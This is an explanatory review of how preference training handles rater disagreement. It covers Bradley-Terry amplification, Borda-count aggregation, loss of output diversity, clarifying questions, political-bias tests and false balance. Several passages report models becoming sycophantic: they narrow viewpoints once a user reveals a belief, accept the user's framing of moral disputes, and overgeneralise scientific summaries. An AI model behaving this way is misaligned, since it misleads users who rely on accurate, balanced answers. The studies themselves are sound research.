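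### Four kinds of multi-answer question

A question can have several defensible answers for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

- The wording may be ambiguous. "When did the First World War end?" could refer to the armistice of November 1918 or the Treaty of Versailles of June 1919. A good response gives both dates. If each reading needed a page of explanation, it would be better to ask which one the user meant.
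- The evidence may be divided, as it is on what caused the war. A good response sets out the main accounts with the evidence for each, and says which have more support among historians. It does not give equal space to a theory that hardly anyone holds.
- People's values may differ. Two people can agree on everything conscription did in 1916 and still disagree about whether a state may force anyone to fight. A good response separates the facts from the moral question, gives the best case for each side and leaves the choice to the user.
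- The task may have many good outcomes. Someone who asks for a poem about the armistice wants one good poem, not a survey of possible poems. But if a whole class of schoolchildren asks for one, the poems should differ.

These reasons often overlap. The answer to "Who was to blame for the war?" depends on evidence about what each government did, on a moral view of what deserves blame, and on whether "blame" means causing the war or being at fault for it.

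### What training does with a 60 to 40 split

Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry formula matches their choices when

s(A) − s(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405

If the model starts out giving each answer half the time, the formula with β from the earlier section on amplification gives these odds after training:

p(A) / p(B) = exp(0.405 / β) = 1.5^(1/β)

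With β = 1, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time, matching the raters. The share rises to 69 per cent with β = 0.5 and about 98 per cent with β = 0.1, so a modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model's answers. Even a 51 to 49 split becomes 60 to 40 at β = 0.1. The model's starting point makes little difference at that value. With the original 60 to 40 split among raters, a model that initially favoured B by four to one would still end up giving A about 94 per cent of the time.

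The calculation is the same whatever the raters disagreed about. Raters may have chosen A because they were thinking of the armistice, found the case against Germany more convincing, approved of conscription or preferred poems that rhyme. In each case the reward gap is 0.405 and B almost disappears. The harm varies, though, because getting too many rhyming poems matters much less than hearing only the case against Germany.

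Many developers lose information about disagreement even earlier, because they take a majority vote among the raters before training. If three of five raters prefer A, the reward model learns from a single label that prefers A, just as it would if all five had agreed.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instruction the rater was following. For example, Anthropic had raters judge some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the input to a reward model trained on the combined data does not include which instruction applied.

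The main example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. They mark down answers that mention it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This benefits most users slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college.

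As an invented example, suppose that reading about the grant leaves 80 students 1 point worse off each and the other 20 students 20 points better off each. Mentioning it then helps students by 3.2 points on average. But a comparison records only which answer someone preferred, not how much it mattered to them, so the answer without the grant wins by 80 to 20. At β = 0.1, a model that was equally likely to give either answer before training would afterward mention the grant about once in a million answers.

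Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from raters' comparisons of answers can always rank those answers by their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. Asking people to rate the benefit directly could work in principle, but it would give more influence to those with the most extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

They also prove that the standard method instead ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. This is the share of raters who prefer an answer to another one, averaged over all the other answers. For example, 100 raters might compare three accounts of the war's causes, one stressing German policy, one the alliance system and one mobilisation plans. Sixty rank them in that order, and the other 40 put the alliances first, mobilisation second and German policy last.

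| Account | Preferred to German policy (%) | Preferred to alliances (%) | Preferred to mobilisation (%) | Borda count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German policy | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Alliances | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Mobilisation | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

The reward model gives the alliance account the highest score, although a majority prefers the German account to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda rule. There is some case for this result, since no rater put the alliance account last, but it depends on including the mobilisation account, which no rater put first. If the developer had left it out, the German account would have won 60 to 40.

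Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 who favour the German account ranked the alliance account last, its Borda count would fall to 40 and the German account would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but a political group that sends feedback to a public chatbot might.

Aggregation is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. A rater's tiredness might add this kind of variation. Disagreement between schools of historians does not, because it leads some raters to score particular answers higher and others to score them lower.

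The theorem about the Borda count assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also points out that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endlessly many answers. So the theorem is a better guide to the goal of reward model training than to the scores that trained reward models will give.

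### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual raters' judgements in two preference datasets made up mainly of real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. Leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The public version of HelpSteer2 contained only about 10,000 pairs because its creators had removed those with high disagreement.

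The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. The table shows the share of disputed pairs with each main cause other than refusals. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| More than one reading of the request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
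| Technical depth | 10 | 10 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

One user asked, for example, whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depended on the person. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One answer described what the server does, and the other imitated its command prompt. In both cases, a rater could reasonably prefer either answer.

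So most of this disagreement was not carelessness, but little of it was about the kind of question the Oxford researchers worry about. The categories include ambiguous requests and matters of taste, but none covers questions on which the evidence is divided, and values come up mainly in disputes over what a model should refuse to do. Some disputes about evidence may be among the "errors", since raters can take an interpretation they reject for a factual mistake, as the annotator in Wang's French Revolution example may have done.

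Reward models' scores did not reflect the disagreement among raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap between two answers' scores was smaller when raters had been sharply divided. On their measure, 1 means that the gaps perfectly separate divided pairs from agreed ones, and 0.5 is chance. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority votes got 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and two large public reward models got 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. All four results are below 0.5, so the gaps on divided pairs were, if anything, slightly larger.

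Training on every rater's vote instead of the majority's barely changed this (0.438 and 0.489). That is surprising, because in the ideal calculation a 60 to 40 split produces a much smaller gap than a unanimous vote. These reward models apparently learned which features tend to win but not which prompts people disagree on. The 60 to 40 example may therefore understate the gap that the first step produces. If a reward model treats a split vote like a unanimous one, the gap will be larger than 0.405 and the minority's answer will disappear even at a moderate β.

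Reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer did somewhat better. They can represent an answer that some people love and others dislike. The best versions reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. These scores are well short of reliable, but they show that the votes contain usable information about disagreement.

On MultiPref, language models acting as judges were no more sensitive to disagreement among raters. The judge named a winner in 73.8 per cent of disputed pairs and in 73.1 per cent of pairs where raters agreed on a winner. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner a little less often when raters disagreed (57.3 per cent) than when they agreed (64.6 per cent).

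### Clarifying questions and single-turn ratings

An ambiguous request often calls for a clarifying question, but raters may undervalue one. They usually compare possible next replies without seeing what happens afterwards. A direct answer is complete when they read it, while a clarifying question has not yet given the user anything. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models tend to guess what the user meant, but they did not test the idea on human raters.

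Their alternative is to judge a reply by how the conversation turns out. One of their examples is a question about "football", which means different sports in different countries. Suppose 60 of 100 users mean soccer and 40 mean American football. A direct answer about soccer can satisfy at most 60. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers each user correctly, it can satisfy all 100. Single-turn ratings tend to hide this advantage because the raters never see the second answer.

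The researchers tested the idea on short factual questions from Google searches, using simulated users instead of people. Each question had one or more accepted answers, and each simulated user wanted one of them. The researchers labeled a clarifying question by how many users eventually got the answer they wanted, and favored a direct answer if the two tied. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the expected answers it found.

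| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Examples of clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Examples, then a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Examples, then two-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Two-turn labels improved the score for every model, while an existing single-turn reward model had mixed effects. But the models in the last three rows always asked something, so the comparison shows which questions they learned to ask, not whether single-turn ratings discourage asking. The two-turn labels also came from the answer keys of similar questions, an advantage the single-turn reward model lacked.

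The gain was also large on questions with only one accepted answer, where there should have been little to clarify (for Llama 2, from 25.4 when answering directly to 38.3). The simulated users had access to the intended answer. The researchers removed replies that contained it word for word, but the remaining replies may still have given hints.

Knowing when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could either answer or ask a clarifying question chose to ask about 56 per cent of the time. Its choices matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7 per cent of cases, compared with 52.1 per cent for asking at random at the same rate. It was better at recognising when it could answer correctly without help.

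Automatic judges may add to the pressure on models not to ask clarifying questions. On ambiguous requests, a judge tested by Zhang, Wang and colleagues scored clarifying questions 6.94 out of 10 on average and answers that covered several readings 8.48. Both strategies are good, and the judge's preference would suit a question like "When did the war end?", where giving both dates is quicker than asking. In a separate benchmark, they found six ambiguous prompts to which one of the models had replied with a question, and the judge marked that reply as the loser in five.

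Clarifying questions are most useful when the user has one reading of the question in mind. A student who asks what caused the war usually doesn't favor a particular school of historians, and asking her to choose one could lead the model to simply agree with her choice.

### Opinions before and after feedback training

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers with Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. It measured how closely the probabilities each model assigned to a survey question's options matched the answers of the public and of particular groups. Models trained only on text were closer to people with lower incomes and less education, while those trained with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One model trained with human feedback gave President Biden more than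 99 per cent approval, although the country was divided.

The shift is in the same direction as the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in public reward models. However, the models Santurkar's team compared differed in more than feedback training, and that training included example answers as well as ratings. The experiment also used multiple-choice questions, which don't let a model explain both sides.

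*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared several models before and after such training, using a personality questionnaire and survey questions asked in many countries. After training, the models generally concentrated their answers on fewer options and matched the spread of human answers less well. The 60 to 40 example predicts this pattern, but the study did not separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of supervised fine-tuning.

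### Variety in summaries and poems

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, came closer to isolating the effect of the ratings. They compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after RLHF, and had each write 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike.

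Not all of their results showed a loss of variety. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Nor did early tests on general instructions, although the researchers suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. The RLHF model also wrote better summaries, according to GPT-4, and did better than the fine-tuned model on news articles, which it had not been trained to summarise.

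Kirk and colleagues mostly used β = 0.05. When they raised β, the summaries of each post became less varied, even though a larger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. This result conflicts most with the calculation using β. The formula describes the best possible solution, and real training evidently does not always come close to it, so the example with β = 0.1 does not predict what a given developer will get.

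A model can lose variety even when raters have no preference about content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour typical text because it is familiar and easy to read. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. The more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. But typical answers may also be clearer, so some of α may not be bias.

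If the reward includes α × log p_old(answer), then among answers of equal quality

p_new(answer) is proportional to p_old(answer)^(1 + α/β)

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, which makes the exponent 6. If the starting model gives one account of the war 60 per cent of the time and an equally good one 40 per cent, training changes those shares to about 92 and 8 per cent. The raters in this example have no view about the war, but they prefer more familiar wording, which favours the account that is more common in the training text. The measured values of α use average probability per token, so they do not fit directly into this calculation. The example gives some support to the worry of Mittelstadt and colleagues that models replace truth with consensus, and shows how human feedback could make the problem worse.

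Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a model with 70 billion parameters, at successive stages of its training. On a scale where 100 per cent means maximum variety in meaning, its continuations of poems scored 45.4 per cent before fine-tuning, 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but the larger drop came earlier, when the model was trained to imitate example answers. Raters' preferences therefore cannot fully explain the loss of variety.

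Supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model's output less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the data, output can be either less or more varied than the text it should match, and that fine-tuning can correct the mismatch in either direction. The paper contrasts this with preference training, which earlier studies have found to reduce variety.

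Much of the lost variety is recoverable. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked the preference-trained Tülu 3 for five poems with a probability for each, instead of one poem, its diversity score rose from 10.8 to about 30 per cent. In another test, a model asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves Liam behind. Asked for several stories with probabilities, it wrote about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapses mid-set. The trained model could still write other stories, but an ordinary request rarely produced them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap. Models gave the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls where several should have been equally likely.

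### When uniform answers are better

Less variety in a model's answers is an improvement when only one answer is right. If 60 per cent of raters know that the First World War began in 1914 and 40 per cent miss the error in an answer that gives 1916, a model that answers 1914 in 98 per cent of cases is better than one that reproduces the raters' 60/40 split. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much variety makes responses random and unhelpful. Reducing variety hides minority views, but it also removes occasional mistakes as long as the majority is right.

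More varied answers are not always less accurate, though. Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested models on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". When asked directly, the models repeatedly named a few states, including California and Texas. When asked for a list of answers with probabilities, they gave a wider range, and nearly all the answers were still correct.

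For contested questions, variety between answers may also be undesirable. A model that blamed Germany in 60 per cent of its answers and the alliance system in 40 per cent would match the split among raters, but each student would read only one side. Students would learn more from a model that gave them all the same fair account of both positions, even though its answers would not vary. Sorensen and colleagues call a response that covers the range of reasonable answers "Overton" pluralism and a matching spread of answers "distributional" pluralism. Kirk's team and Zhang and Yu's team used measures that compare answers with one another, which cannot distinguish a model that repeats a balanced account from one that repeats a one-sided account.

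## How trained models answer ambiguous and contested questions

A finished assistant's answers depend on its original training text, the example answers used to fine-tune it, its feedback training and, in many products, a system prompt (instructions that the developer places before every conversation). Most tests of finished models measure the combined effect, so they can show how a model handles a contested question but usually not which influence is responsible.

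### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models repeat themselves and one another. From real chatbot conversations, they collected 26,070 requests with no single right answer, then had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. They tested more than 70 models and report on 25 in detail, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. To compare two answers, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. Matching embeddings score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0.

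When one model answered the same request several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

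Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this baseline is too low, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. It instead measures the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61.2 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but some comes from repeated ideas. Jiang and colleagues now describe the figure for unrelated requests as only a guide to the scale.

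The best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in Jiang's study, and found a river in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

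People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model could have learned this habit from its original training text alone. Neither team knows how often people would choose the river today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause. Feedback training probably contributes, as it did to the loss of variety in Tülu 3's poems. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people thought the answers were about equally good. Feedback training could therefore contribute by amplifying small differences in score between equally good answers, though they did not test this.

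The prompt also affects how often models give the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. With these instructions, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers the researchers could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise.

More than half of the requests in Jiang's collection involve creative writing, where repetition does little harm to any one reader. For a contested question, it matters more whether the repeated answer covers the main positions.

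### How many viewpoints an answer covers

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage by asking people whether they felt represented. They gave 1,208 Americans three questions each from a set of 60, of which 15 were on political disputes and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. For each question, participants wrote their own opinion, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' opinions. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

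coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found

A model's OvertonScore is its average score over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only two of them, held by 61 and 5 per cent of participants, would score 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The table gives the unweighted scores, adjusted for question difficulty.

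| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

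The models scored above 0.17, the score for covering exactly one viewpoint per question. But even combining the best answer for each viewpoint from all eight models would score only 0.69. The ranking also depends on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on the political questions, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others.

A model can score 0.39 without having left out 61 per cent of the reasonable positions. A group whose average rating is 3 counts as not covered, yet someone may give a 3 to an answer that states their opinion fairly but briefly among several others. The number of viewpoints also varies widely. On defunding the police, the algorithm found 17, of which o4-mini covered 12 and Llama 3.3 covered 4.

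Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only finished models, so the scores cannot show what feedback training did. Meta said it wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues, but Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly lower than Llama 3.3 on both sets of questions. Comparing these two models provides only weak evidence, and the differences are too small to show a decline, but they give no sign that Meta's effort widened coverage.

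Models seem to give a narrower range of views when they know the user's opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the range of claims people made in real discussions, and reports that models covered that range less well once the user had revealed a belief. The paper attributes this to sycophancy. The experiments by Shapira and colleagues showed that feedback training can increase sycophancy.

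### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, scored the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

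- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for political bias, and the two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower than earlier models. OpenAI's own reference answers scored above zero. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias, but the figure is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

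A grader from the same model family as the tested model may share its blind spots. OpenAI says it designed the test for training as well as evaluation. If GPT-5 trained on similar questions, some of its improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for Democratic health policy and another to argue for Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Some models ran with their developer's system prompt and others without one.

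| Model | System prompt | Even-handed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94 |
| GPT-5 | No | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66 |

A model can do well on this measure by writing two equally good one-sided answers. Claude Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, but in only 46 per cent of its answers, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35 per cent. Leaving out opposing views is reasonable when the user asks for a persuasive essay. But a student who asks for the case against Germany in 1914 doesn't see the equally good defence that another student received.

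GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92 per cent of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85 per cent. Agreement between models makes the result less dependent on one developer's grader, but two models can misplace the political centre in the same way. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning.

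To make Claude even-handed, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward answers that fit written character traits, such as explaining different perspectives with nuance and avoiding strong partisan positions where reasonable people disagree. It also puts rules for political discussion in Claude's system prompt, which it says can make a substantial difference. Anthropic does not give separate scores for Claude with and without these measures. The table does show that a system prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, since Gemini scored highly without one and Llama 4 came last with one.

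### How users see the same models

Users had judged models less favourably earlier in 2025. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models and showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 assessments, and both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Participants saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

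These results can be consistent with high scores in the developers' tests. A model may write equally good essays for both parties when asked to, yet lean to one side when the user does not specify one. Most of the models in Anthropic's test also came out after this study. The people in the study judged slant, not accuracy, so they could see a correct statement as partisan.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their own scores with these ratings for seven models and 15 questions. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to look less neutral (a correlation of −0.41), though with only seven models that could easily be chance. Still, o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on these political questions, and the public rated it the second most slanted, so perceived neutrality is a poor measure of coverage.

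A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), models given this instruction expressed more ambivalence, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them. A developer could therefore change part of the slant with a system prompt, whatever its cause.

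The cause of the lean is harder to establish. Santurkar's team compared models with and without human feedback but did not isolate the effect of the feedback. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models, available only through their developers, expressed more progressive cultural views than models with published weights. Developers differ in the training text, ratings and behaviour rules they use, and any of these differences could produce the gap.

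### Summaries that claim too much

Scientific findings usually have limits, and an accurate summary has to keep the important ones. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in 200 adults at one hospital. The summary "The drug reduces pain" is a broader claim because it also covers children, other hospitals and people with other illnesses, and someone who reads only the summary cannot tell which limits were left out.

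*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

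This fits the Oxford researchers' description of careless speech. Reward models' bias against hedging could encourage it, since a sentence about "200 adults at one hospital" may seem less useful than one about a drug that works. But the study compared finished models and did not isolate any stage of training. News reports and press releases often drop the same limits, so models could have learned to do so from their original training text. The decline in newer models does not identify the cause either, because developers changed the text, the examples and the ratings between versions.

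Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. If that helps, part of the problem comes from how developers run the model, and they could reduce it without retraining.

### Training a model to argue about moral dilemmas

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind compared the same model before and after training, which makes the cause much easier to identify. They wanted to improve the moral judgement of Gemma 4 4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for good arguments.

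The researchers took moral dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*. A larger Gemma model wrote out the two conflicting duties in each dilemma as logical statements, and a program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This left 156 dilemmas with no easy compromise. They asked the model to argue each one from five ethical traditions, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, which gave 780 training prompts.

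For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, then acted as judge and compared every pair. It judged each of the 28 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie. The researchers then estimated a strength s for each answer using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows ties:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + ν × e^s(B))

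The parameter ν, which is greater than 1, allows for ties. If ν is 2 and two answers are equally strong, each has a one in three chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is also one in three. The reward was the answer's strength minus a penalty for being longer than the others, and training favoured answers whose reward exceeded the average of the other seven.

The table shows how the model changed on questions it had not trained on. The last column shows the original model with four chosen examples in its prompt and no further training.

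| Measure (%) | Before | After training | Examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | – |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call the trained model "decisive but pliable". Its verdicts were firmer and held when the options were swapped, but they still depended on how the user described the situation. Suppose a user writes, "My sister betrayed me by selling our grandmother's piano. How do I make her apologise?" A pliable model's answer assumes that selling the piano was a betrayal and states firmly what the sister must do. If the sister describes the same dispute, the answer may favour her just as firmly.

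The shift in framing was small. When a larger Gemma model re-scored the answers, its scores also showed an increase, but they often differed from the first judge's on individual cases. The fall in accuracy on fables does not depend on a model's judgement, but it was only about three points. The clearest result is that the model's verdicts became twice as stable under reordering while its sycophancy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only for stable answers would have seen an improvement.

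Training caused this change, and the reward explains much of the new style. Answers that used words such as "must" and "should" more often tended to receive higher rewards than other answers to the same prompt, and these words became much more common. Connectives such as "because" and "even if" became rarer, so the model gave fewer explanations and concessions.

The judge also rated arguments separately on their logic, their rhetoric and how well they dealt with the dispute. On the model's own answers, its overall verdicts followed the ratings for dealing with the dispute most closely and those for rhetoric least, so it was not simply rewarding what it rated as rhetoric. On human-written arguments, when the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with people 78.5 per cent of the time. Training with a judge that assesses arguments reasonably well can therefore still make a model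 sound more certain without improving the model's judgement.

No person rated the trained model's answers, so this is evidence about automated feedback, not human raters. Examples in the prompt also made the model more decisive and far more willing to accept the user's framing, so feedback training is not the only way to produce this combination. The researchers trained one small model and ran each version once, but two variants of the experiment showed the same gap between stability and judgement.

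### Models that set out several positions

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to present more than one side. Anthropic's character training rewards this directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models specifically to cover several defensible views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used a main model, several models for particular communities and another model to combine their answers. The newer method is meant to avoid that complexity.

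Some widely used models now treat opposing requests alike quite reliably. Four of the six models in Anthropic's test did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and o4-mini covered 12 out of 17 viewpoints on defunding the police in a single answer. These results count against the view that feedback training must favour one answer. The successes are narrow, however, since models are much better at giving both sides equal help than at representing every group in one answer.

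### False balance

A model that always presents two sides makes a different mistake when one side is wrong. It treats a settled question as open, which is called false balance. "Are people the main cause of recent global warming?" is settled, and a good answer says yes and gives the evidence. "Should a poor country limit its use of coal to slow that warming?" is open because the answer depends on how to weigh present poverty against future harm, so a good answer presents the case for each side.

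The coverage formula treats these questions alike. Suppose 70 of 100 participants accept that people are the main cause of warming and the other 30 blame natural changes. An accurate answer that satisfies only the first group scores 0.5, or 0.7 in the weighted version. An answer that calls the evidence evenly divided might satisfy both groups and score 1. An answer to the coal question that satisfies both sides would deserve a score of 1.

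Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their definition of a reasonable answer from Sorensen's team. An answer qualifies if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The second condition admits popular errors. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing questions about values rather than facts, but their formula counts every group equally regardless of size, which can still produce odd results. On a question about gay conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 each satisfied groups that made up 82 per cent of participants but scored only 0.15, because those were two of 13 groups. Some of the other 11 may have had good reasons for their views, but the score does not depend on whether they did.

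The developers' written rules handle the two questions better. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. OpenAI's test penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. By either standard, a model should answer yes to the question about warming and present both sides of the one about coal.

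Anthropic's scoring is less careful than its rule because the grader checks for similarly strong evidence in both answers. This suits the coal question, but accurate answers about what research supports a human cause of warming and what research supports a natural one will differ in strength. A grader that applied the criterion literally would mark down a model for giving them. OpenAI's version avoids this problem as long as its grader correctly identifies which views are legitimate. Neither company reports separate scores for settled and open questions.

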